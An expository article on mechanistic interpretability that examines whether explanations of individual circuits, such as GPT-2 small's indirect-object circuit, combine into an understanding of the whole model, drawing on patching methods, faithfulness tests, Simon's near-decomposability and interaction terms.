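# Whether understanding a model's individual circuits gives understanding of the whole model

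## Transformers, circuits and how components are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine and alter quantities inside a network, usually to explain one behaviour at a time. They look for the small set of internal parts that produces the behaviour and call that set a circuit. Published circuits cover tasks such as continuing a repeated phrase, comparing two numbers and working out which of two people received a gift. Each circuit explains a small part of what a model does. Whether enough circuits together would explain the whole model depends on how independently the parts act. If one part's contribution changes with the state of the others, describing each part alone gives an incomplete explanation.

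Nearly all the evidence on this comes from transformers, the network design behind current language models.

### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

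Between input and output the model holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. A stack of layers then works on it, each layer consisting of several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Heads and blocks never replace the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the accumulating vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the whole arrangement as one sum:

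stream after layer *L* = embedding + all outputs of the heads and MLP blocks in layers 1 to *L*

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. Each position gets a score based on how well its key matches the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix.

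Because all outputs are added to one sum, a head in the ninth layer receives the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and blocks. It may respond to only part of this input. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a single head uses only a small subspace, so two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap, although nothing in the architecture prevents overlap.

Some of the steps that follow the shared sum are nonlinear, so the effect of removing two components can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. If every later step were linear, the two would be equal. Suppose a neuron outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If two heads each add 0.8 to its input, either alone produces nothing, but together they produce 0.6, and there is no meaningful way to say how much of that 0.6 belongs to the first head. The softmax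 inside attention couples contributions in a different way. Its weights must sum to one, so a component that raises the score of one word lowers the weight on every other word.

Layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before a head or block uses it, so a large output from one component shrinks the share of the rest. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this aside, on the grounds that for a given input the rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant. This simplification is fair for reading a model's weights but less safe when a researcher deletes a component, because the deletion changes the vector and can change the constant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that such dependence between components, measured with interaction terms, vanishes when the computation downstream of a component is affine (linear apart from a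 constant) over the range the test covers.

### Circuits, and a task to study them on

A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern in the vectors that corresponds to some concept). One example is head 9.9, which is head 9 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with or without the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models is about the smallest known. An early attention head adds to each token information about which token came before it, and a later head uses that information to find what followed the current token last time. Given A B C A B, the two heads raise the logit of C.

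The standard larger example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and varied which name came first. A simple rule solves every prompt: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

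They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one (here, logit("Mary") minus logit("John")). Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this measure over probabilities for two reasons. If a component raises the logits of names in general, its effect cancels out, and the difference is close to a sum of the components' contributions. However, damage that only lowers the wrong name's logit can look like an improvement.

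### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. For example, researchers can replace the output of head 9.9 with zeros and measure how far the logit difference falls. But zero is an arbitrary choice, and later components may rely on the head's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name.

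A third option is to take the replacement from one other prompt. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, as the Mary and John sentence above does, and the corrupted prompt is a changed version that does not. For IOI the usual corruption puts in three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer. The choice of corruption determines what the test can detect. If the corrupted prompt changes the names but keeps the repetition, components that register the repetition do the same thing on both prompts, and the test will not reveal them.

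Activation patching means running the model on one of these prompts while setting some components to the values they had on the other. Either prompt can supply the values.

- Noising starts from the clean prompt and gives a component its corrupted value. The noising effect is the amount of behaviour lost. Example: run the Mary and John sentence, insert the output head 9.9 had on the Alice sentence, and record the drop in the logit difference.
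- Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and gives a component its clean value. The denoising effect is the amount of behaviour that returns. Example: run the Alice sentence, insert the output head 9.9 had on the Mary and John sentence, and record how far "Mary" gains on "John".

Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other, using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising identifies both components, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted, whereas the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of everything before it.

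Researchers can find a circuit by patching one component at a time, then check it by ablating everything outside it at once. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour under this ablation. Wang and colleagues kept their circuit, mean-ablated the remaining heads, and got a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. On this measure, the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

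The 87 per cent figure depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes of method. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. Taking replacement values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position. Scores also varied widely between prompts under any one method, so a circuit that matches the model on average can differ greatly from it on a given sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the components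 that determine that a name should come next ought to use zero ablation, and one who takes those components for granted ought to use mean ablation.

More than one circuit can also pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit from 13 heads and found that its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, at least as close as that of their own circuit. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or formed a whole group with one function. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal created a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads with different functions, and Wang and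 colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Wang and colleagues found them by working backwards from the logits. They first identified the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's value only along chosen routes to later components. In the Mary and John sentence, the groups work as follows.

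| Group | Heads | Acts at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes down its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Finds "went" through the previous token heads' record, and so also signals where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers away from both (S is the subject, "John") |
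| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Contributes little until someone ablates the name movers, then takes over their function |

The evidence for these labels is uneven. It is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence is also good for the S-inhibition heads, whose output carries one signal for which name is repeated and another for where that name first appears. Wang and colleagues reversed these signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when they reversed the name signal,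 to −0.99 when they reversed the position signal, and to −3.16 when they reversed both, which is about as strong a preference for "John" as the model normally has for "Mary". The evidence is weaker for two of the induction heads and one duplicate token head, whose attention patterns are loose enough that Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy". Why the model has negative name movers is a guess, but perhaps they hedge against confident mistakes.

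The account predicts that if the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 per cent to 23 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing about the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads do things on these sentences that their analysis does not cover.

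The circuit also contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in their main experiments. When they ablated the blocks one at a time, only the first seemed to matter much. Ablating the other eleven together, however, took the logit difference to −1.1, so that the model favoured the wrong name. The model's performance on the task therefore depends on those eleven blocks as a group, but the circuit includes no description of what they do.

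GPT-2 small is old and tiny by present standards, but it remains a common test case because researchers worked out its IOI circuit by hand, including by ablating whole groups of heads, before automated searches became the norm. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mainly studies models about a hundred times larger, but it returns to GPT-2 small because other researchers had already established which head does what, so nobody could suspect that the components were chosen to suit the paper's theory. The example is limited as evidence because the heads in this circuit fall into groups with distinct functions, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn against assuming that other tasks and models divide up so neatly.

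## The argument from understood parts to an understood model

Circuit research rests on the hope that if researchers explained every behaviour of a model as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues explained how a model identifies indirect objects, the collected explanations would explain the whole model. This hope relies on the hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the explanatory view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. But explanations extracted one at a time need not fit together. The argument from understood parts to an understood model needs six premises.

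### Six premises

1. Each behaviour has a circuit. Everything the model does divides into behaviours, and a small set of components carries out each one. The set has to be small, because the whole network trivially carries out every behaviour. A behaviour that no small set of components can reproduce would falsify this.
2. Researchers can state a component's effect without mentioning the state of the others. This is false if the same change to the same component moves the output by different amounts, depending on what the rest of the model is doing.
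3. The effects of groups follow from the effects of their members. Two groups whose members match one for one in their separate effects, but whose joint effects differ, would falsify this.
4. Circuits for combined tasks follow from the circuits for their parts. This fails if a combined task relies on components that belong to none of the separate circuits, or on connections that the separate studies gave no reason to expect.
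5. Circuits are specific and unique enough to count as parts. This fails if very different circuits pass the same tests for one behaviour, or if one circuit serves unrelated tasks equally well. The cruder 13-head circuit for indirect objects is already some evidence against uniqueness.
6. Explanations found on some inputs hold on all of them. Inputs on which the model still shows the behaviour but produces it in another way would falsify this.

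Premise 2 implies premise 3, but not the reverse. If removing head A always lowers the logit difference by 1, whatever state the rest of the model is in, and removing head B always lowers it by 0.5, then removing both must lower it by 1.5. In a chain of amplifiers, however, the total amplification is the product of each stage's amplification. Removing a stage that doubles the signal lowers the total from 20 to 10 in one chain and from 200 to 100 in another, so the stage has no fixed effect. But anyone who knows each stage's amplification can still calculate the effect of removing any group of stages. An interaction between two components therefore refutes premise 2 but does not settle whether premise 3 is true.

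### Sums, rules and wholes that resist prediction

A whole can depend on its parts in three ways.

- The whole is the sum of the parts. The mass of a pile of stones is the total of their masses.
- The whole follows from the parts plus a known and manageable rule of combination. The amplifier chain is like this, with multiplication as the rule.
- Nobody can predict the whole from separate study of the parts. Only tests on the parts acting together reveal what they do.

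Parts of a model interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Such interactions refute only the claim that the whole is the sum of its parts, because a rule for how the parts combine may still account for the difference.

Whether a researcher can predict the joint effect of several parts also depends on what they recorded when studying each part separately. In the earlier example of two heads that activate a neuron only together, a researcher who tests each head alone and records only the neuron's output cannot predict the joint effect. They could predict it exactly if they instead recorded what each head adds to the neuron's input and knew the neuron's threshold.

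A neural network always has a rule of combination in one sense, because its weights and code determine everything it does. But that rule is as complicated as the model, and using it amounts to running the model. A manageable rule has to be much shorter. A rule with one correction for each pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would need 10,296 corrections, which would be tedious but usable. If every possible group of heads needed its own correction, the rule would need more than 10<sup>43</sup>, which is too many to use.

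In 1970 the biologist Richard Levins drew a similar threefold distinction, which Wimsatt (2006) quotes and develops in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as a mean. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement matters too, but one can study and completely specify each part in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are. Wimsatt adds that a property that depends on arrangement can still be explained. An electronic oscillator consists of an inductor, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of them oscillates alone, but one can derive the oscillator's frequency from their properties using standard theory.

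Wimsatt calls a property aggregative if it depends on the parts alone and not on their organisation. It must meet four conditions:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not its kind.
- Taking the system apart into groups and putting the groups back together leaves the property unchanged.
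- The parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing the property.

Mass meets all four conditions however one divides the system, but volume does not, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. The amplifier chain meets them when amplification is measured in ratios, as engineers do with decibels, but only if every stage is perfectly linear and the stages are connected in a row. Real amplifiers miss very faint signals and lack the power to fully amplify loud ones, so their order matters.

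Within a single run, a transformer looks aggregative. A researcher can list what each component added directly to the logit difference, and apart from the final rescaling, these contributions sum to the total in any order and any grouping. But the list does not predict what happens when something changes. If the researcher removes the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attend to different words and their own contributions change. A name mover placed in the first layer would have no S-inhibition signal to respond to. The logit difference therefore fails at least the conditions on rearrangement and on mutual help, so the model is not the sum of its parts. It could still follow from its parts by some manageable rule.

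Wimsatt warns mainly that people easily see aggregativity that is not there. They study a system under narrow conditions in which it behaves almost like the sum of its parts, and later forget the conditions. Wimsatt compares this to approximating a curve by a straight line near one point and concluding that the curve is straight. The warning applies to circuits because the result of Vaidvanathan and colleagues on affine computation implies that a test on very similar prompts may find no interactions where a broader test would find many.

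Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, also points out that a property may be aggregative under one division into parts and not under another. A property that is not aggregative when the parts are attention heads may therefore still be aggregative when the parts are learned features or groups of heads. He recommends using the four conditions to choose between divisions. This is sensible here, but it makes premise 5 harder to satisfy, because researchers then have to justify their choice of parts as well as their description of each one.

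### Near-decomposability

Some systems are not the sum of their parts but are still easy to study in pieces. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls these systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles inside a room insulate badly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the temperature within each room is nearly uniform, so one thermometer per room is enough, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building is at the same temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, through their average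 temperatures.

Simon describes this with a matrix whose entry *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. In a nearly decomposable system, the large entries form blocks, one for each room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Very few conceivable matrices have this structure, but Simon argues that natural systems often do, and that this is a large part of why people can understand them. His "empty world hypothesis" is that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all the possible interactions.

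There are several reasons to doubt that circuits are as separate as rooms in a building. If they were, the argument for understanding a model through its circuits would be strong, because researchers could explain each circuit on its own and then briefly describe what passes between them.

Simon's theorem is about systems that settle down over time. A transformer passes each token through its layers once, so there is no long run in which the details average out. The only part of the theorem that applies to transformers is the pattern of strong and weak links.

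The components also share a channel, the residual stream, which links every head and block. Household consumption plays a similar role in an economy, with strong links to almost every industry, and Simon had to loosen his definition of near-decomposability to account for it. Some links through the residual stream may be weak, but the architecture has nothing like the insulated walls between rooms in Simon's example.

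The heat matrix's fixed entries are another difficulty. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, identifies non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. If a neuron has a threshold, one head's influence on it can depend on whether another head is active, so no single number describes that influence.

It is unclear whether Simon's explanation of why living things are nearly decomposable also applies to neural networks. He illustrates it with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution similarly produces complex forms much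 faster when it can build on stable intermediate forms. But training starts with every component of the network in place and adjusts them all in small steps, and a half-formed circuit does not fall apart between steps.

Simon also questioned his own evidence, suggesting that the world may appear to consist of neat subsystems because people fail to notice or understand the parts that do not. Published circuits may have the same bias. Researchers tend to choose behaviours that look simple, and a search that finds no compact circuit is less likely to become a paper.

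### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that interpretability does not compose, meaning that a system built from interpretable pieces is not necessarily interpretable. Wentworth knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for the processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it. He understands each piece and how the pieces connect, but not what goes on inside the trained network. He applies this to the suggestion that ten thousand researchers could each interpret one little circuit, arguing that the more pieces there are, the more of the problem lies in putting them together.

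Some commenters accepted the claim but thought it weak, because people can choose parts that do compose. They argued that engineers do this all the time in very complicated systems that are still interpretable. For example, someone who understands transistors can see how a few of them form a memory cell, then think only about memory cells. On this view, the remaining work is more engineering than research. Another commenter doubted that people understand such systems that well, since high-level interpretations of them seldom come with solid guarantees.

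The engineering reply shows that interpretability sometimes composes, which Wentworth did not deny. The reply is also less convincing for systems that nobody designed. An engineer gives a memory cell a narrow interface so that nothing outside depends on its internal details, and discards designs whose parts interfere. Nobody did this for GPT-2's attention heads. Training rewarded the network for predicting text, which put no pressure on it to remove interference that didn't harm the predictions. Wimsatt raises the same worry about biology, asking whether intuitions from taking apart a competitor's machine are any guide to an organism.

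Wentworth's example also has a weakness, because the same transistors and lines of code would run an untrained network and so cannot contain what the network learned. Circuits are an attempt to find the parts that training shaped. Understanding the transistors does not give understanding of the network, but this is weak evidence about whether understanding the circuits would.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue more broadly, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort because its foundational assumption is flawed. They say that large networks are complex systems, which do not reduce to tidy explanations of small parts. A poor record would be consistent with this, but equally consistent with a usable rule for combining the parts that is simply hard to find. Nor does a system's complexity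 show that it can't be understood through its parts. Simon defined a complex system as one whose properties are not trivial to infer from its parts and the laws of their interaction, and he thought many such systems were nearly decomposable. Experiments are needed to determine whether large networks are too.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a more limited point that is harder to dismiss. They separate three questions that researchers tend to conflate: whether a component matters to a behaviour, what job it does, and how the jobs depend on one another. Ablation can establish that a component matters, but the resulting loss of performance is often compatible with several different jobs. Even a complete list of jobs doesn't show how they depend on one another.

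An experiment on mice illustrates this. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts which movement is coming. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might need the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either side can maintain the activity, and a link between them lets one restore it in the other. This rule is fairly simple, but studying one side at a time would not have revealed it, so the experimenters had to disturb both together.

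### How complete an understanding has to be

How much this matters depends on what people want from interpretability. Leo Gao defends an ambitious, long-term bet on finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviours, arguing that deep understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. Neel Nanda favours a pragmatic approach of working on real models, judging progress by empirical feedback, and accepting partial understanding.

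The pragmatic aim doesn't require most of the six premises. Suppose a developer wants to detect when a model is helping with a cyberattack. A monitor that reads one feature and catches most attacks in testing is useful even if that feature interacts with hundreds of others. The developer still relies on premise 6, because attacks outside the test set may activate different features.

Claims that something is absent from a model are much harder to support. To show that nothing in a model would lead it to deceive its users, researchers would have to account for all of its components, including any that have a noticeable effect only in combination. Partial understanding cannot support such a claim, though the ambitious programme could in principle. Even a perfect circuit for every known behaviour would not be enough if premises 3 and 4 failed, because new combinations of inputs could then produce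 behaviour that none of the circuits predicts.

### Formal requirements for explanations that compose

Two recent proposals set conditions that explanations of parts must meet to combine into an explanation of the whole model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to separate a model's syntax (its parts and how they connect) from its semantics (the functions the parts compute). A researcher can explain a part by its place in the structure or by the function it computes, and the paper requires the two explanations to agree. If someone calls head 9.9 a name mover because of where it sits in a circuit diagram, a person who saw only what the head computes should describe it the same way. Otherwise researchers may give different labels to parts that do the same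 thing, or describe what a model does without explaining how.

Agreement alone is too easy, because "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call compositional faithfulness. From the explanation of each part, it must be possible to rebuild what the part computes:

distance(the part's actual function, the function rebuilt from its explanation) ≤ ε, for every part

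The researcher chooses how to measure distance and which inputs count. Gauderis and colleagues hold that if every part passes, combining the rebuilt parts recovers the whole model's behaviour. This is guaranteed when ε is zero. Otherwise, small errors in early parts can grow as later parts process them.

They also want explanations to be short, and measure the length of a model's description as

length of the wiring diagram + total length of the descriptions of the parts

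Splitting a part into smaller pieces makes each piece simpler but adds connections between them. If the diagram of these connections grows exponentially, nobody can work through the combinations, and the explanation is useless even if every piece of it is correct. A "manageable" rule of combination can therefore be defined more exactly as one that avoids this growth. Gauderis and colleagues expect the diagram to avoid it, because any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently breaks down into a moderate number of pieces that each depend on only a few variables. But that result shows only that the function has such a breakdown. A trained network may compute the function in a messier way, and researchers may not be able to find the simpler breakdown.

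Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, directly address accumulating errors. They treat an explanation as a human-readable program with one step for each step of the network. One mapping translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The program must pass four tests, each on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

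| | One step alone | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Starting from the network's own previous state, the program's step gives the same symbols as the network's step | Starting from the input, the program reaches the same symbols as the network |
| Final answer | Putting the program's step in place of the network's leaves the answer unchanged | Putting all the program's steps so far in place of the network's leaves the answer unchanged |

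Most published work tests only single steps, and passing those tests does not guarantee passing tests of the whole chain. If each of 100 steps is wrong on a different 1 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the tests on a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve small logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions, such as "*x*<sub>0</sub> or not *x*<sub>2</sub>", and the model has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies all ten. It was right 99.76 per cent of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer converts the text into a list of conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond when particular assignments satisfy all the conditions, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons responds strongly.

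Two programs, one detailed and one simple, describe what the 34 neurons compute. The detailed program got the pattern of active neurons wrong on about 18 per cent of puzzles, and the simple one on about 31 per cent. But when the programs replaced the network up to that point, the final answer changed on only about 1.3 per cent of puzzles with the detailed program and 0.3 per cent with the simple one. A researcher who looked only at answers would therefore have preferred the simple program, although it describes the neurons less accurately.

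The substitution also relied on boosting the active neurons. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when translating the program's symbols back into activations. Without this boost, the answer changed on about 25 per cent of puzzles with the detailed version and 13.5 per cent with the simple one. They suggest that the network sometimes relies on the combined effect of moderate responses from several neurons, which is lost when each neuron is described as simply on or off.

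A one-layer model that adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113 gives a more encouraging result. Nanda and colleagues explained this model in 2023, with evidence for the separate steps but not for the steps chained together. Palumbo and colleagues tested the chain and found a perfect match, so at least one complete explanation of a very small network holds when its steps are combined. The match depends on counting two internal states as the same whenever they have the same later effects. When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the second step had an error rate of 1, the worst possible.

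Even together, the four tests can miss errors in a network with parallel branches. If two components do the same job, a researcher may explain both wrongly and not notice, because when either one is replaced, the other still does the job. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stricter test that replaces every possible set of components. They acknowledge that nobody can run it efficiently in its present form, since the number of sets doubles with each added component.

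## Interaction terms: when a component's effect depends on the others

Premise 2 says that researchers can state a component's effect without mentioning the state of the others. Nobody can test every set of components, but researchers can test this premise with only two experiments on one component. In the first, they noise the component while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. In the second, they denoise it while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. If the component's effect is fixed, the output will change by the same amount both times. The interaction term is the difference between the two amounts.

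### Four runs of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the interaction term from four runs. In their notation, *a* is the clean prompt, *a′* is the corrupted prompt, and M is the component. M(a) and M(a′) are its values on those prompts, and Y is the output score, such as the logit difference.

- Y(a) is the score on the clean prompt.
- Y(a′) is the score on the corrupted prompt.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the score on the clean prompt when M has its corrupted value.
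- Y(a′, M(a)) is the score on the corrupted prompt when M has its clean value.

The two effects and their difference follow:

noising effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

interaction term: INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

A positive INT means the component contributes more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a negative INT means it contributes less. Researchers usually report the average over many pairs of prompts.

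The same four terms also give INT as the difference between two effects of changing everything except M. The first, Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)), is the effect when M keeps its clean value, and the second, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), is the effect when M keeps its corrupted value. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a medical statistics paper, interprets the formula this way. The interaction therefore belongs jointly to the component and the rest of the model, and the arithmetic gives no reason to credit it to one over the other.

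The full difference between the two prompts splits into three parts:

Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT

PDE, the pure direct effect, is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), or the change in Y when everything except M takes its clean value. Sometimes INT is the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither works without the other, so PIE and PDE are both zero even though the patient recovers.

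The abbreviations come from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect, but authors disagree about which is which. Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses Pearl's definition. Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural" for the one that corresponds to noising, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow him. The noising quantity is also called the "total indirect effect", one of several combinations listed in *Causation, mediation and explanation*. A published "indirect effect" may or may not include INT, depending on which prompt the experimenters started from.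 Most circuit studies now start from the clean prompt, so their importance scores include INT.

### AND, OR and addition

Suppose that components A and B both feed a third component, and that each is on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising find different components. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are on, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, which can be taken here as giving the number of inputs that are on. The results of testing A are:

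| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt (A on, B on) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean prompt, A corrupted (A off, B on) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, A clean (A on, B off) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt (A off, B off) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| INT | +1 | −1 | 0 |

With an AND gate, A matters only if B is on, as it is in the clean run. With an OR gate, A matters only if B is off. With an ADDER gate, A has the same effect either way, so premise 2 holds. In the earlier example, the head that copies "Nobel" is one input to an AND gate and the word "Peace" is the other, so "the rest of the model" can include the prompt's embedding.

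A search that uses only one kind of patching can miss one of a gate's inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* gives the example of an AND gate with inputs A and B, and a greedy search that tests components in turn and never revisits a decision. The search starts with everything corrupted and gives A its clean value. The gate stays off, so the search drops A from the circuit but leaves it at its clean value. When the search then gives B its clean value, the gate turns on, so it keeps B. The resulting circuit contains only the input that was tested last. Noising, which starts from clean values and corrupts components, finds both inputs of an AND gate but, as *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes, fails to recover a complete OR gate.

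The OR case is an old difficulty in the philosophy of causation. Counterfactual theories hold, roughly, that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. When two causes are each enough on their own, neither passes this test, although together they are responsible for the effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has the same problem because most of its causal methods rely on such theories.

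### Why the sign depends on the direction of the test

INT measures the interaction between one component and all the others. Researchers also measure the interaction between two components by comparing the effect of changing both with the sum of the effects of changing each alone. The sign of the result depends on whether they add the components to the corrupted model or remove them from the intact one.

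For the AND gate, adding either A or B alone to the corrupted model gains 0, and adding both gains 1. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the individual gains by 1, so the interaction is +1. Removing either A or B alone from the intact model loses 1, and removing both also loses only 1. The joint loss is 1 less than the sum of the individual losses, so the interaction is −1. For the OR gate, the interaction is −1 when adding and +1 when removing.

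This holds for any two components. Let *f*(1, 0) be the output when A is clean and B is corrupted, and so on:

adding: [*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,0)] − [*f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)] − [*f*(0,1) − *f*(0,0)] = *f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0)

removing: [*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,0)] − [*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,1)] − [*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0)] = −*f*(1,1) + *f*(1,0) + *f*(0,1) − *f*(0,0)

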